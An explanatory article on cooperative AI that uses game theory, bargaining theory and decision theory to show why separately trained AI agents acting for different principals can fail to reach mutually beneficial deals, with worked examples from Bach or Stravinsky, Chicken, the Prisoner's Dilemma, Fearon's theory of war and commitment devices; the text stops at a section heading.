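# How AI Systems Can Avoid Costly Coordination Failures: Game Theory, Machine Learning and Decision Theory

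## What is a costly coordination failure between AI systems?

A coordination failure is an outcome that leaves every party worse off than another outcome they could have reached together. This happens when two drivers meet on a single-lane road and both refuse to back up, or when a strike costs a union and an employer each more than the gap between their last offers. AI systems can fail in the same way when they act for different principals, the people, companies or states they represent. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provides terms for describing these failures. A young research field called cooperative AI applies game theory to machines.

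Suppose two companies want to run a joint venture and have to agree on how to share the proceeds. Each trains its own AI agent to negotiate, without consulting the other company about the training. The first company thinks the fair arrangement is the one that creates the most total value, even if most of it goes to one side. The second thinks the fair arrangement is an equal split. Each trains its agent to insist on its own principle and walk away from anything else. The talks collapse, even though either arrangement would have been better for both companies than no venture. Both agents did what their companies wanted, but the companies had chosen incompatible principles of fairness, each of them defensible.

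*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this setting, in which principals train systems separately and then deploy them in a shared environment. The paper calls the clash normative disagreement. Agents can also fail to reach a deal for other reasons, such as private information, but normative disagreement can prevent a deal even when both sides know everything about the game.

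### Payoffs, equilibria and the fallback

A payoff matrix lays a game out as a grid. One player picks a row, the other picks a column at the same time, and the cell where the choices cross gives what each gets, the row player's number first. The numbers measure how much each party values the result, in whatever units it cares about. In the smallest useful example, two agents must settle on one of two data formats, and the exchange only works if both pick the same one:

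| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, writes that John Nash proposed it as a general solution concept in 1951. Here, both players choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no player can do better without another doing worse, and both of these equilibria are Pareto-optimal. But because equilibrium concerns stability rather than waste, a game can easily have an equilibrium that wastes a great deal.

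The *disagreement point* is the pair of payoffs the parties get if they reach no deal. In the data-format game it is (0, 0). In a negotiation it is what each side keeps after walking out, and in a war it is what remains after the fighting. The further this point lies below the deals that were available, the more costly the failure.

### Three kinds of game

The data-format game is a *pure coordination problem* because it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the players do not care which one they reach. They can still fail to coordinate, for instance if they communicate over a noisy channel, but not because their interests conflict. One agent can solve the problem by sending the word "A", provided the other can read it.

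Talking helps even when one of the options is risky. Stag Hunt is the classic case. In the version in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), two hunters earn 3 each if both hunt the stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 2. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) explains that announcing "stag" is enough for both to hunt it, because a partner who believes the announcement will hunt the stag, and the speaker then does best to follow through.

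A *social dilemma* is harder, because each party gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other player does (0 instead of −1 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of −3 against a defector). The only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection at (−2, −2), even though both players would prefer the (−1, −1) they would get by cooperating. Clifton notes that international-relations scholars have long interpreted arms races this way, since both sides build up arms although both would prefer mutual disarmament.

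Even a small conflict of interest can produce such a result. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the overall quality is the lower of the two choices. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The same incentive to undercut exists at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is quality 0, where each agent gets 2. The agents' payoffs never differ from the quality of the service by more than 4 points, and adding more quality levels can make the bonus arbitrarily small relative to the range. Two agents can therefore each be almost perfectly aligned with what people want and still fail to deliver it together.

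For all that, everyone in a Prisoner's Dilemma knows what cooperation would look like. There is one cooperative outcome and the difficulty is getting people to stick to it. In a *mixed-motive coordination problem* there are several Pareto-optimal equilibria, the parties rank them differently, and failing to settle on the same one hurts both. (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this a bargaining problem.) Chicken is the best-known example. Two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. With Clifton's payoffs:

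| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Clifton uses a looser definition that also counts Chicken as a social dilemma, but Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma in the way that matters to a negotiator. Defecting is not always best, because a driver facing someone who goes straight does better to swerve. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise, each going straight one time in ten, so they crash on average once in a hundred meetings. If each driver plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, both go straight and they crash every time.

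Talking helps much less here than in Stag Hunt. One driver can announce an intention to go straight, but the other can pretend not to hear or believe it. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that two players may still collide even if they can talk as much as they like. A commitment that the other driver can see, such as throwing the steering wheel out of the window, would work, but Clifton worries that both drivers have reason to do it first.

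"Mixed-motive" is a broader label than "mixed-motive coordination problem". It covers any game in which interests partly overlap and partly conflict, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a course page from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives two reasons why the field concentrates on these settings. Most real interactions are mixed-motive, and commercial incentives are more likely to solve the fully cooperative cases, since a company that owns a fleet of warehouse robots will pay to stop them from blocking each other. The page also considers whether developers could just build friendly, generous agents. They could, but buyers will want agents that are strategic and hard to exploit. In Chicken, an agent that always gives way gets its principal the worse outcome every time it meets one that does not.

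### Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky

The joint venture from the beginning has the structure of another classic game. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together, but they disagree about which one. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues use an asymmetric version:

| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The row player represents the first company and the column player represents the second. Arrangement B creates the most value, 5 points in total, of which the row company gets 4. Arrangement S creates only 4 points but splits them evenly. If both choose the same arrangement, neither gains by switching alone, because the one that switches gets 0. Agreeing on B and agreeing on S are both Pareto-optimal. When each agent insists on its own company's principle, row plays B, column plays S, and the result is (0, 0), which is also the disagreement point.

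The game has a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise. The row player chooses B two thirds of the time and the column player chooses B one third of the time. They choose different options five times out of nine, with average payoffs of about 1.33 for the row player and 0.67 for the column player. Each would do better if they always coordinated on the option it likes less.

The players do better if they can mix the two deals together, so that both play B with some probability *p* and both play S otherwise. Their expected payoffs are then 2 + 2*p* for row and 2 − *p* for column, which form a straight line from (2, 2) to (4, 1) as *p* goes from 0 to 1. Every point on the line is Pareto-optimal, and moving along it always raises one player's payoff and lowers the other's, so the players still need some way to select a point.

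A *welfare function* is a rule that does this by scoring outcomes on the players' combined payoffs. Four are prominent in the economics literature. In what follows, V₁ and V₂ are the players' payoffs, d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point, and M₁ and M₂ are the best payoffs each could get from any deal.

| Rule | What it asks for | Choice in this game |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the largest V₁ + V₂ | (4, 1) |
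| Egalitarian | the largest minimum of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂, among Pareto-optimal outcomes | (2, 2) |
| Nash | the largest (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | a Pareto-optimal outcome where (V₁ − d₁)/(V₂ − d₂) comes closest to (M₁ − d₁)/(M₂ − d₂) | (3, 1.5) |

The utilitarian rule maximizes total payoff, 4 + *p*, so it always selects B (*p* = 1). The egalitarian rule maximizes the smaller payoff, which is column's 2 − *p*, so it always selects S (*p* = 0). The Nash product is (2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which is largest at *p* = ½, an even mixture worth 3 to row and 1.5 to column. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides gains in proportion to the most each side could get. That is 4 for row and 2 for column, so row should get twice as much as column, which again gives (3, 1.5).

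Without the mixture, the players can choose only B or S, and the Nash rule does not select between them because their products are equal (4 × 1 = 2 × 2).

The Nash result also depends on the fallback. Suppose the row company had an outside offer worth 1 to it, which moves the disagreement point to (1, 0). The product becomes (1 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*) and peaks at *p* = ¾, which gives row 3.5 and column 1.25. The outside offer does not change the utilitarian result. Two companies could therefore agree to use the Nash rule and still disagree about what would happen if they failed to reach a deal.

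### The axioms that divide the rules

All four rules have two properties that hardly anyone disputes. They select Pareto-optimal outcomes, and they are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names doesn't change how good an outcome is. These properties are enough to rule out some deals. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues give the example of a game with equilibria at (15, 10) and (1, 11), both Pareto-optimal. An impartial rule must score (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both players, so the rule must select (15, 10). The same argument doesn't work for (4, 1) and (2, 2), because swapping the players turns (4, 1) into (1, 4), which is better than (2, 2) for one player and worse for the other. The choice then depends on the further axioms on which the rules differ.

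*Invariance to rescaling.* Payoffs have no natural unit, so perhaps rescaling one player's payoffs should not change the choice. If we double all of column's payoffs, the two deals become (4, 2) and (2, 4). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still select the even mixture. The egalitarian rule switches from S to that mixture, now worth 3 to each player, and the utilitarian rule becomes indifferent. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules both assume that a point for one company is comparable to a point for the other. Some people find that assumption harmless, and others think it is meaningless.

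*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that removing deals the rule did not choose should not change its choice. If we remove every deal on the line that is better for row than (3, 1.5), the Nash rule still selects (3, 1.5). But row's best possible payoff drops from 4 to 3, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now selects roughly (2.57, 1.71), even though its earlier choice is still available.

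*Resource monotonicity* requires that nobody end up with less when there is more to go around. If column's payoff from B rises from 1 to 1.2, the Nash rule selects (3.5, 1.4), so the improvement lowers column's payoff from 1.5 to 1.4. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, column gains slightly, to about 1.56. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues credit the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with this property without qualification, but the guarantee holds only while the best payoff available to each side stays the same. If row's payoff from B rises from 4 to 6 instead, column's payoff under the same rule drops to about 1.43.

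| Rule | Invariant to rescaling | Independent of irrelevant alternatives | Resource-monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | no | yes | no |
| Egalitarian | no | yes | yes |
| Nash | yes | yes | no |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | yes | no | yes, with the limit above |

No rule has every property. Where the parties can mix deals by lottery, the Nash rule is the only one that combines Pareto-optimality and impartiality with the table's rescaling and independence properties. Kalai–Smorodinsky is the only one that keeps the first three but has monotonicity instead of independence. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft of March 2021 by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, mentions in passing another argument for the Nash rule: if two bargainers take turns making offers, the outcome approaches the Nash one as they become more patient. That is a reason to expect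 the Nash outcome, though not obviously a reason to call it fair. The draft also describes the experimental evidence on which rule people prefer as inconclusive.

So a company that builds its agent around any one of these rules can defend the choice in good faith, but it can also use that defense to hide self-interest. Utilitarianism gives the row company a high payoff of 4, for example, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company chose it on principle or for the payoff.

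### Why a coin toss settles some games

The ordinary version of Bach or Stravinsky is symmetric:

| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The players still disagree about which concert to attend, but they can settle it with a fair coin that both can see, playing B on heads and S on tails. Each has an expected payoff of 2.5, and the total is as high as it can be. Once the coin has landed, neither gains by ignoring it, because going to the other concert alone is worth 0. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. It is optimal under every impartial welfare function, so both principals can accept it even though one is a utilitarian and the other an egalitarian.

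The coin is essential because, without a shared signal, the equilibrium that treats both players alike has each of them randomising separately. Every finite symmetric game has such an equilibrium, and equal treatment could make it an obvious choice. In this game, however, players who choose it fail to coordinate slightly more than half the time and earn an average of 1.2 each, less than either would get by conceding.

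In the asymmetric game, tossing the same coin gives the players expected payoffs of (3, 1.5), but their principals may disagree about using it. A principal committed to the Nash rule will accept the coin. A utilitarian wants it weighted so that it always lands on B, and an egalitarian wants it always to land on S. Even two principals who favor a lottery must bargain over the odds. Few real negotiations put the two sides in symmetric positions, so the asymmetric game is the better model for most of what companies would ask their agents to do.

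### Repetition and the folk theorem

The standard explanation of how self-interested parties cooperate is that they interact repeatedly. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of the "grim trigger" strategy in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. With the payoffs above, permanent cooperation is worth −1/(1 − γ). Defecting now yields 0 in this round and −2 in every later round, for a total of −2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is ½ or more, so two sufficiently patient players can cooperate in equilibrium without outside enforcement.

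The *folk theorem*, a family of theorems, generalises this point. If players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for any feasible combination of average payoffs in which each player gets more than it could secure against opponents trying to minimise its payoff. The threat of punishment sustains each of these equilibria, as it does under grim trigger.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem helps by adding a cooperative equilibrium where there was none. All four welfare functions select mutual cooperation, so there is no disagreement about which outcome to aim for. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the theorem adds far more equilibria than the players need. By randomising, row can secure about 1.33 per round whatever column does, and column can secure about 0.67. Every deal on the line from (2, 2) to (4, 1) gives both players more than these amounts, so patient players can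 sustain any of them, including B every round, S every round, strict alternation for an average of (3, 1.5), and B in two rounds out of three. Many wasteful arrangements below the line also qualify. Repetition therefore turns a game with two plausible deals into one with infinitely many, each with punishments for players who depart from it.

Those punishments become dangerous when the players have different deals in mind. An agent that expects alternation will treat an opponent's playing B every round as a breach and retaliate. The opponent, which expects B every round, will then treat the retaliation as a breach. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may pick an equilibrium slightly better for itself, and that the combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. In the joint venture, if one agent always insists on B and the other on S, both get 0 every round, less than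 either could have secured by tossing a private coin. A player who could reconsider would change course, but a company that has fixed its agent's policy before deployment may not get to reconsider in time.

Repetition has other limits. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that some games happen only once, and give nuclear war as an example. They also cite work on networks of players in which a gradual change in conditions tips the whole group from full cooperation to none, so relying on repetition seems risky.

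### Origins of the research

This problem predates AI. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) analysed the tactics of both open and tacit negotiation. In one example, a house buyer acts for a board of directors and can prove that the board has authorised only $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. The buyer wins the negotiation because the seller must take that price or lose the sale. The tactic fails if the seller has made an equally firm commitment to $19,000. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues see a trained policy as a modern counterpart to the board's instruction, because it fixes in advance which trade-off between the principals' goals the agent will pursue, and two such policies can be incompatible before the agents meet.

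Clifton turned this into a research agenda in January 2020 at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on conflict between advanced AI systems. Clifton calls destructive conflict, coercion and long-lasting social dilemmas "cooperation failures", and argues that the losses could grow as the actors become more powerful. Clifton also argues that machines may change the game itself, because they may be able to commit more credibly than people can, model one another in more detail, and modify themselves or build successors.

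In December of the same year Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, named the field and widened its scope. They separate the "vertical" problem of getting a machine to do what its principal wants, the usual concern of AI alignment, from the "horizontal" problem of several principals whose preferences all count. They also thought machine learning had focused on the wrong kinds of game. Of the 144 distinct two-player games with two actions each that arise from ranking the outcomes, the great majority contain some common interest, yet machine learning's famous successes came in chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In a rough keyword-based count, 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on such pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics. A decent technical reason for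 this preference is that in two-player zero-sum games any equilibrium strategy is as good as any other, so it doesn't matter which one a player chooses.

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld listed equilibrium selection among the field's central problems and called for new game theory to fit agents that can be copied or simulated, or whose code can be read line by line. In a talk with the same title, Conitzer (2023) described the Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that pursues this work and its particular interest in what he calls "tragedies of algorithmic interaction".

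The author list of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a list of the field's researchers. The report, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, has more than forty authors, including Clifton, Conitzer and Oesterheld, as well as Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson from the 2020 paper. Newer work, such as *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), still cites both the 2020 paper and the 2025 report.

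## Why do capable agents fail to reach deals that benefit both?

Better negotiators would avoid some failures to reach a deal that both sides prefer to no deal. Conitzer describes a pricing failure that a slightly smarter program would have prevented. Two Amazon sellers used programs that each set a price as a multiple of the other's, one at just under 1 and the other at about 1.27. The price of a book on fly genetics climbed to about $24 million before someone intervened, while the older edition sold for around $35.

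Political scientists have long faced the same puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that because fighting is costly to both sides, both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war produces. Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability *p*, and war would cost them c_A and c_B, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. A expects *p* − c_A from fighting and B expects 1 − *p* − c_B. Both therefore prefer any peaceful deal that gives A a share between *p* − c_A and *p* + c_B. This bargaining range is c_A + c_B wide, so the more destructive the war would be, the more deals both sides prefer to it. In Fearon's example, two sides with equal chances of winning dispute $100, and fighting costs each $20. War is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30.

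The argument assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling, and that the sides can divide the stakes. Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts. Clifton repeats political scientist Robert Powell's argument that two countries could let a random run of a war simulator they both trust decide who gets a territory. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a real war, without the losses.

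So even if each side thought fighting was worth it, we still have to explain what stopped them from settling. Fearon finds two explanations convincing: private information that the parties have reason to misrepresent, and promises that nobody can enforce.

### Private information

Two agents dispute a prize worth 100, and conflict would cost each of them 10. One of them, the proposer, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The opponent knows its own strength but the proposer doesn't. A strong opponent would win 60% of the time, so it expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and accepts 50 or more. A weak opponent would win 30% of the time and accepts 20 or more. Only two offers are worth considering, because anything between 20 and 50 gives a weak opponent more than it needs and still fails to satisfy a strong one. If *q* is the chance that the opponent is weak, the proposer gets:

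| Offer | Against a weak opponent | Against a strong opponent | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 (accepts) | 50 (accepts) | 50 |
| 20 | 80 (accepts) | 40 − 10 = 30 (fights) | 30 + 50*q* |

Offering 20 is better when 30 + 50*q* exceeds 50, or when *q* is above 40%. At 50%, it yields 55 on average rather than 50, so a proposer that calculates correctly offers 20 and ends up in conflict half the time. Each conflict destroys 20 points, although any split giving the strong opponent more than 50 but less than 70 would have left both sides better off. Neither agent has miscalculated, and a more intelligent proposer would make the same offer unless it could also work out how strong the opponent was.

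Asking the opponent whether it is strong would not help, because a weak opponent that passes for strong gets 50 instead of 20, so both kinds would claim to be strong. Fearon proves a version of this for states. If announcements don't themselves affect either side's payoffs, and the state making the demand does not choose at random, it makes the same demand whatever the other announces, and the risk of war does not change. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and a bluffing Russia would have said the same thing. To be believed, a state has to do something that a less determined state would avoid. Mobilising troops is convincing largely because it creates a real risk of war.

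Sometimes two parties fail to reach a deal because one can't prove its strength without weakening itself. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Most historians think Japan would have compromised, and it would have gained by correcting the Russian estimate. But Russia had no reason to trust Japan's word alone, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI agent would face the same trade-off if proving its capabilities also showed a rival how to counter them.

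Machine learning research provides a little evidence of the problem. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues on negotiation with private information. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to earn more reward, reached agreement with humans less often than a model trained to imitate people. The result shows that optimising for reward can increase breakdowns, but those systems were primitive by today's standards, so it doesn't show how often this would happen now.

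### Would a better procedure help?

The conflict in the worked example depends partly on the rules of the negotiation. A rule that always gave the opponent 50 would prevent it. A proposer that didn't know whether its opponent was weak or strong would prefer this rule to fighting. The rule gives the proposer 50, while fighting is worth 60 against a weak opponent and 30 against a strong one, which averages 45 because the two are equally likely.

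But if the chance that the opponent is weak is above two thirds, no rule can guarantee peace. A peaceful rule has to give weak and strong opponents the same share, because otherwise a weak one would claim to be strong. That share must be at least 50, because a strong opponent won't accept less. This leaves the proposer with at most 50, and at these odds it expects more than 50 from fighting.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) analyses trade between the owner of an object and a potential buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but has only a probability distribution for the other's value. The two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so either party might value the object more. The paper proves that no procedure can ensure the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more if each party acts in its own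 interest, each can walk away whenever it expects to lose by taking part, and nobody outside subsidises the trade.

"Any procedure" includes long conversations and elaborate auctions, and the proof covers them all with the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could ask both parties for their true values in confidence, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and impose the result. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original procedure, which would then not have been in equilibrium. So the proof only needs to show that no honest-reporting scheme works.

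To see how large the loss can be, suppose each party's value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The best possible procedure then produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. A simple game achieves the same result. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller with a chance of trading asks for two thirds of its value plus 25, and a buyer with a chance of trading bids two thirds of its value plus about 8. A seller with a value of 40 asks for about 52 and a buyer with a value of 60 bids about 48, so they miss a trade worth 20. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail this way, but they are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose about 16% of the total possible gains. To make every worthwhile trade happen, an outsider would have to pay a subsidy of about 17 per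 meeting, which is as much as the parties would gain from trade per meeting on average.

The theorem has exceptions. In one example, the seller's value is 1 or 4 with equal probability, and the buyer's is 0 or 3 with equal probability. If they trade at a price of 2 whenever both are willing, they make every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that this stops working if every value from 1 to 4 for the seller and from 0 to 3 for the buyer has even a small probability density. Their model also assumes that the traders are risk-neutral.

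Although perfect efficiency is impossible, the loss need not be large. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that private information need not eliminate more than half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Failing to reach a deal is tolerable when it means losing a modest sale, but more worrying when the alternative is war. Economists still start from the impossibility theorem, as in Figueroa's (2026) study of negotiations over several assets at once, *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*.

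### Promises that nobody can enforce

Conflict can also happen when there are no secrets. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to. Repetition doesn't help, because the victim of the first betrayal is dead and can't punish it.

The same thing can happen between states if striking first confers a large advantage. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, each loses 10 by fighting, and whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time. Each side expects 55 from attacking first, so no division of the 100 gives both enough to keep the peace. Fearon thinks that such an advantage rarely rules out every peaceful deal, but it narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and so makes the other causes of war more dangerous.

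He considers shifts in power a more common problem. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100 in every round, and each values the next round at 90% of the present one, so that permanent possession is worth 1,000. One side has a 70% chance of winning a war now but only a 30% chance from the next round on. War costs it 100, and the winner keeps the prize forever. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 100 = 600 to this side. If it waits, it can get at most 100 in the current round. After that, its rival will be stronger and will concede only enough to deter it from fighting. War would then be worth 0.3 × 1,000 − 100 = 200 to this side, or 180 when discounted by one round, so waiting is worth at most 100 + 180 = 280.

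A deal that gave the declining side 65 in every round would be worth 650 to it and 350 to the rising side, more than either expects from war. But the rising side can't bind itself to keep giving 65 once it is strong enough to stop. The declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it is sure that nobody will attack it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies this reasoning to states racing to build superintelligent AI and argues that commitment problems make a pre-emptive war a significant risk.

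A lack of binding promises also explains the failure in the quality game described earlier, in which Conitzer and Oesterheld show that two almost perfectly aligned agents can ruin a service by undercutting each other. Both agents would sign an enforceable contract to provide the top quality, 7. Without such a contract, 7 is never an agent's best reply, whatever it expects from its partner. Once both agents rule out 7, they can rule out 6 by the same argument, then 5, and so on until only 0 remains. Two agents too simple to follow this argument might stay at 7 and do far better than two good reasoners.

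Learning from experience doesn't obviously avoid this. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms that optimize only the learner's own payoff, including Q-learning and gradient ascent, would converge on zero quality. They also offer another interpretation of the game, in which each agent is perfectly aligned with its own group of people, but the two groups want slightly different things. In that case, aligning each agent better with its own group would not change the outcome.

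### Incompatible commitments

The ability to make binding commitments would solve the problem of broken promises, but it also lets agents commit to refusing deals. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, describes two AI systems dividing a territory. One makes an offer, and war follows if the other refuses. A policy of refusing unfair offers protects an agent from exploitation, even though refusing looks irrational once an offer has been made. An agent might acquire this policy from training that rewarded such behaviour, from imitating people who have it, or from developers hurrying to commit before a rival does. If the two systems disagree about what share is acceptable, one may offer less than the other will accept, and the policy then leads to war.

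Torges argues that greater intelligence would not reliably prevent bargaining failures, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Both governments saw total nuclear war as a catastrophe and would probably have preferred complete surrender, yet they came close to war. Torges claims that a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could still have failed, because no amount of bargaining skill determines which of several acceptable settlements to choose. If they tried to agree on a fair method for settling the dispute, Torges argues, each method would favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the method, then over how to choose the method, and so on indefinitely.

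This shows that intelligence can't guarantee a deal, but it may still help. Better negotiators could invent side payments, notice more possible deals and estimate more accurately what each side would lose in a war. They could also look for what Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out to both parties without any formal reason, such as an even split. Talking makes it easier to find one. Agents could discuss what makes a bargaining rule fair and settle on one that both can accept. Torges allows that many advanced systems might do this, but sees no guarantee that their training will select for it or that they won't have already committed themselves before negotiations begin.

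I think shared training data is a more promising source of focal points than eloquence. If two agents wait until they meet to settle what is fair, each may already have committed itself, whereas agents that learned from the same text may find the same split obvious from the start. Evidence from people gives this some support. Torges cites a study by Henrich and colleagues of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students were usually 42–48%, while average offers across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Upbringing seems to shape what people consider an acceptable offer, so a common upbringing should help them agree. Most studies also find less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one culture, but Torges treats this as weak evidence because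 distrust of strangers could explain it.

Even a common culture can contain several principles of fairness, and a company may train its agent further towards whichever one favors the company. An agent could avoid conflict by accepting any Pareto-optimal deal, but its partners could then exploit it. Agents also cannot always fight briefly and then resume negotiating, because very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments may leave nothing to negotiate over.

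### The prior selection problem

Agents can also clash because they start from different beliefs. A *prior* is the probability an agent assigns to something before seeing the evidence. In Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the standard solution for games with private information, each player does the best it can given its beliefs about what the others know. This solution normally assumes that all players start from the same prior and know that they do. Torges uses the term *prior selection problem* for the lack of a uniquely rational prior.

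In the earlier example of a prize worth 100, the opponent might visibly bind itself to refuse anything below 50. Either a weak or a strong opponent might do this, so the commitment reveals nothing about its strength. The opponent believes that the proposer considers weak and strong equally likely. If so, the demand is safe, because fighting would be worth only 45 to the proposer, less than the 50 it would keep by giving in. But the proposer actually puts the chance of weakness at 80%, which makes fighting worth 54 to it, so it fights. Both agents acted sensibly on their own beliefs, and the opponent's only mistake was about what the proposer believed.

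Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs, and he attributes any remaining disagreement to limited reasoning ability. If Harsanyi is right, smarter agents should disagree less. Torges replies that agents can reasonably start with different prior beliefs, and that a machine-learning system might get its own from the random starting values of its network or from the opponents it met in training. More evidence may not remove these differences, because several models of another agent can fit the same behaviour.

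### Disclosing information on conditions

Computer agents might be able to prove facts about themselves that people can only assert. If the strong opponent could prove its strength, the proposer could treat silence as a sign of weakness, and would learn the opponent's strength either way. Economists call this unravelling. Unravelling can fail when proof reveals too much. In the worked example, a strong opponent gets 50 whether it proves its strength or fights, so even a slight disadvantage to disclosing is enough to keep it silent.

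DiGiovanni and Clifton describe such a case. Country 1 offers to split a territory with country 2 and doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it won't guess. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also discover the weak point, so a strong country 2 keeps them out. If country 1 then thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer and they go to war.

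The proposed remedy is a commitment device that controls both what an agent does and what it discloses, depending on the other agent's device. Country 2's device could admit the inspectors only if country 1's device commits country 1 to a particular split for each level of strength and to not launching a sneak attack. If country 1 submits any other device, country 2 discloses nothing and punishes country 1. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each party at least what it could get while being punished by others whose secrets it doesn't know.

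Here, the agreement doesn't need to make lying unprofitable, because the deal depends on verified strength, which a weak party can't fake. In earlier work by Françoise Forges, agents could make conditional commitments but could not verify each other's private information, so an agreement had to give a weak party no reason to pose as a strong one. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem also depends on that requirement.

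The result requires the parties to share a prior, which sets aside the prior selection problem. Disclosures must also be truthful, commitments must bind, and the parties need a random signal that they all trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither present AI systems nor human institutions have the necessary transparency and commitment ability, and they present the result as an ideal standard. An agent that shows another agent its code could also leak its private information. They suggest keeping this information in a separate module, or putting copies of the agents in a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything it shouldn't. An agent would still have to prove that the code it shows is the code it runs, and separately developed neural networks may not be able to read each other's commitments.

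Disclosure also doesn't determine which deal the agents choose. Once the proposer knows that its opponent is strong, giving the opponent any share between 50 and 70 is at least as good for both as fighting. If one device opens only for a share of 55 and the other only for 65, the agents can still fight even though they are able to verify everything about each other.

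## What happens when separately trained agents meet?

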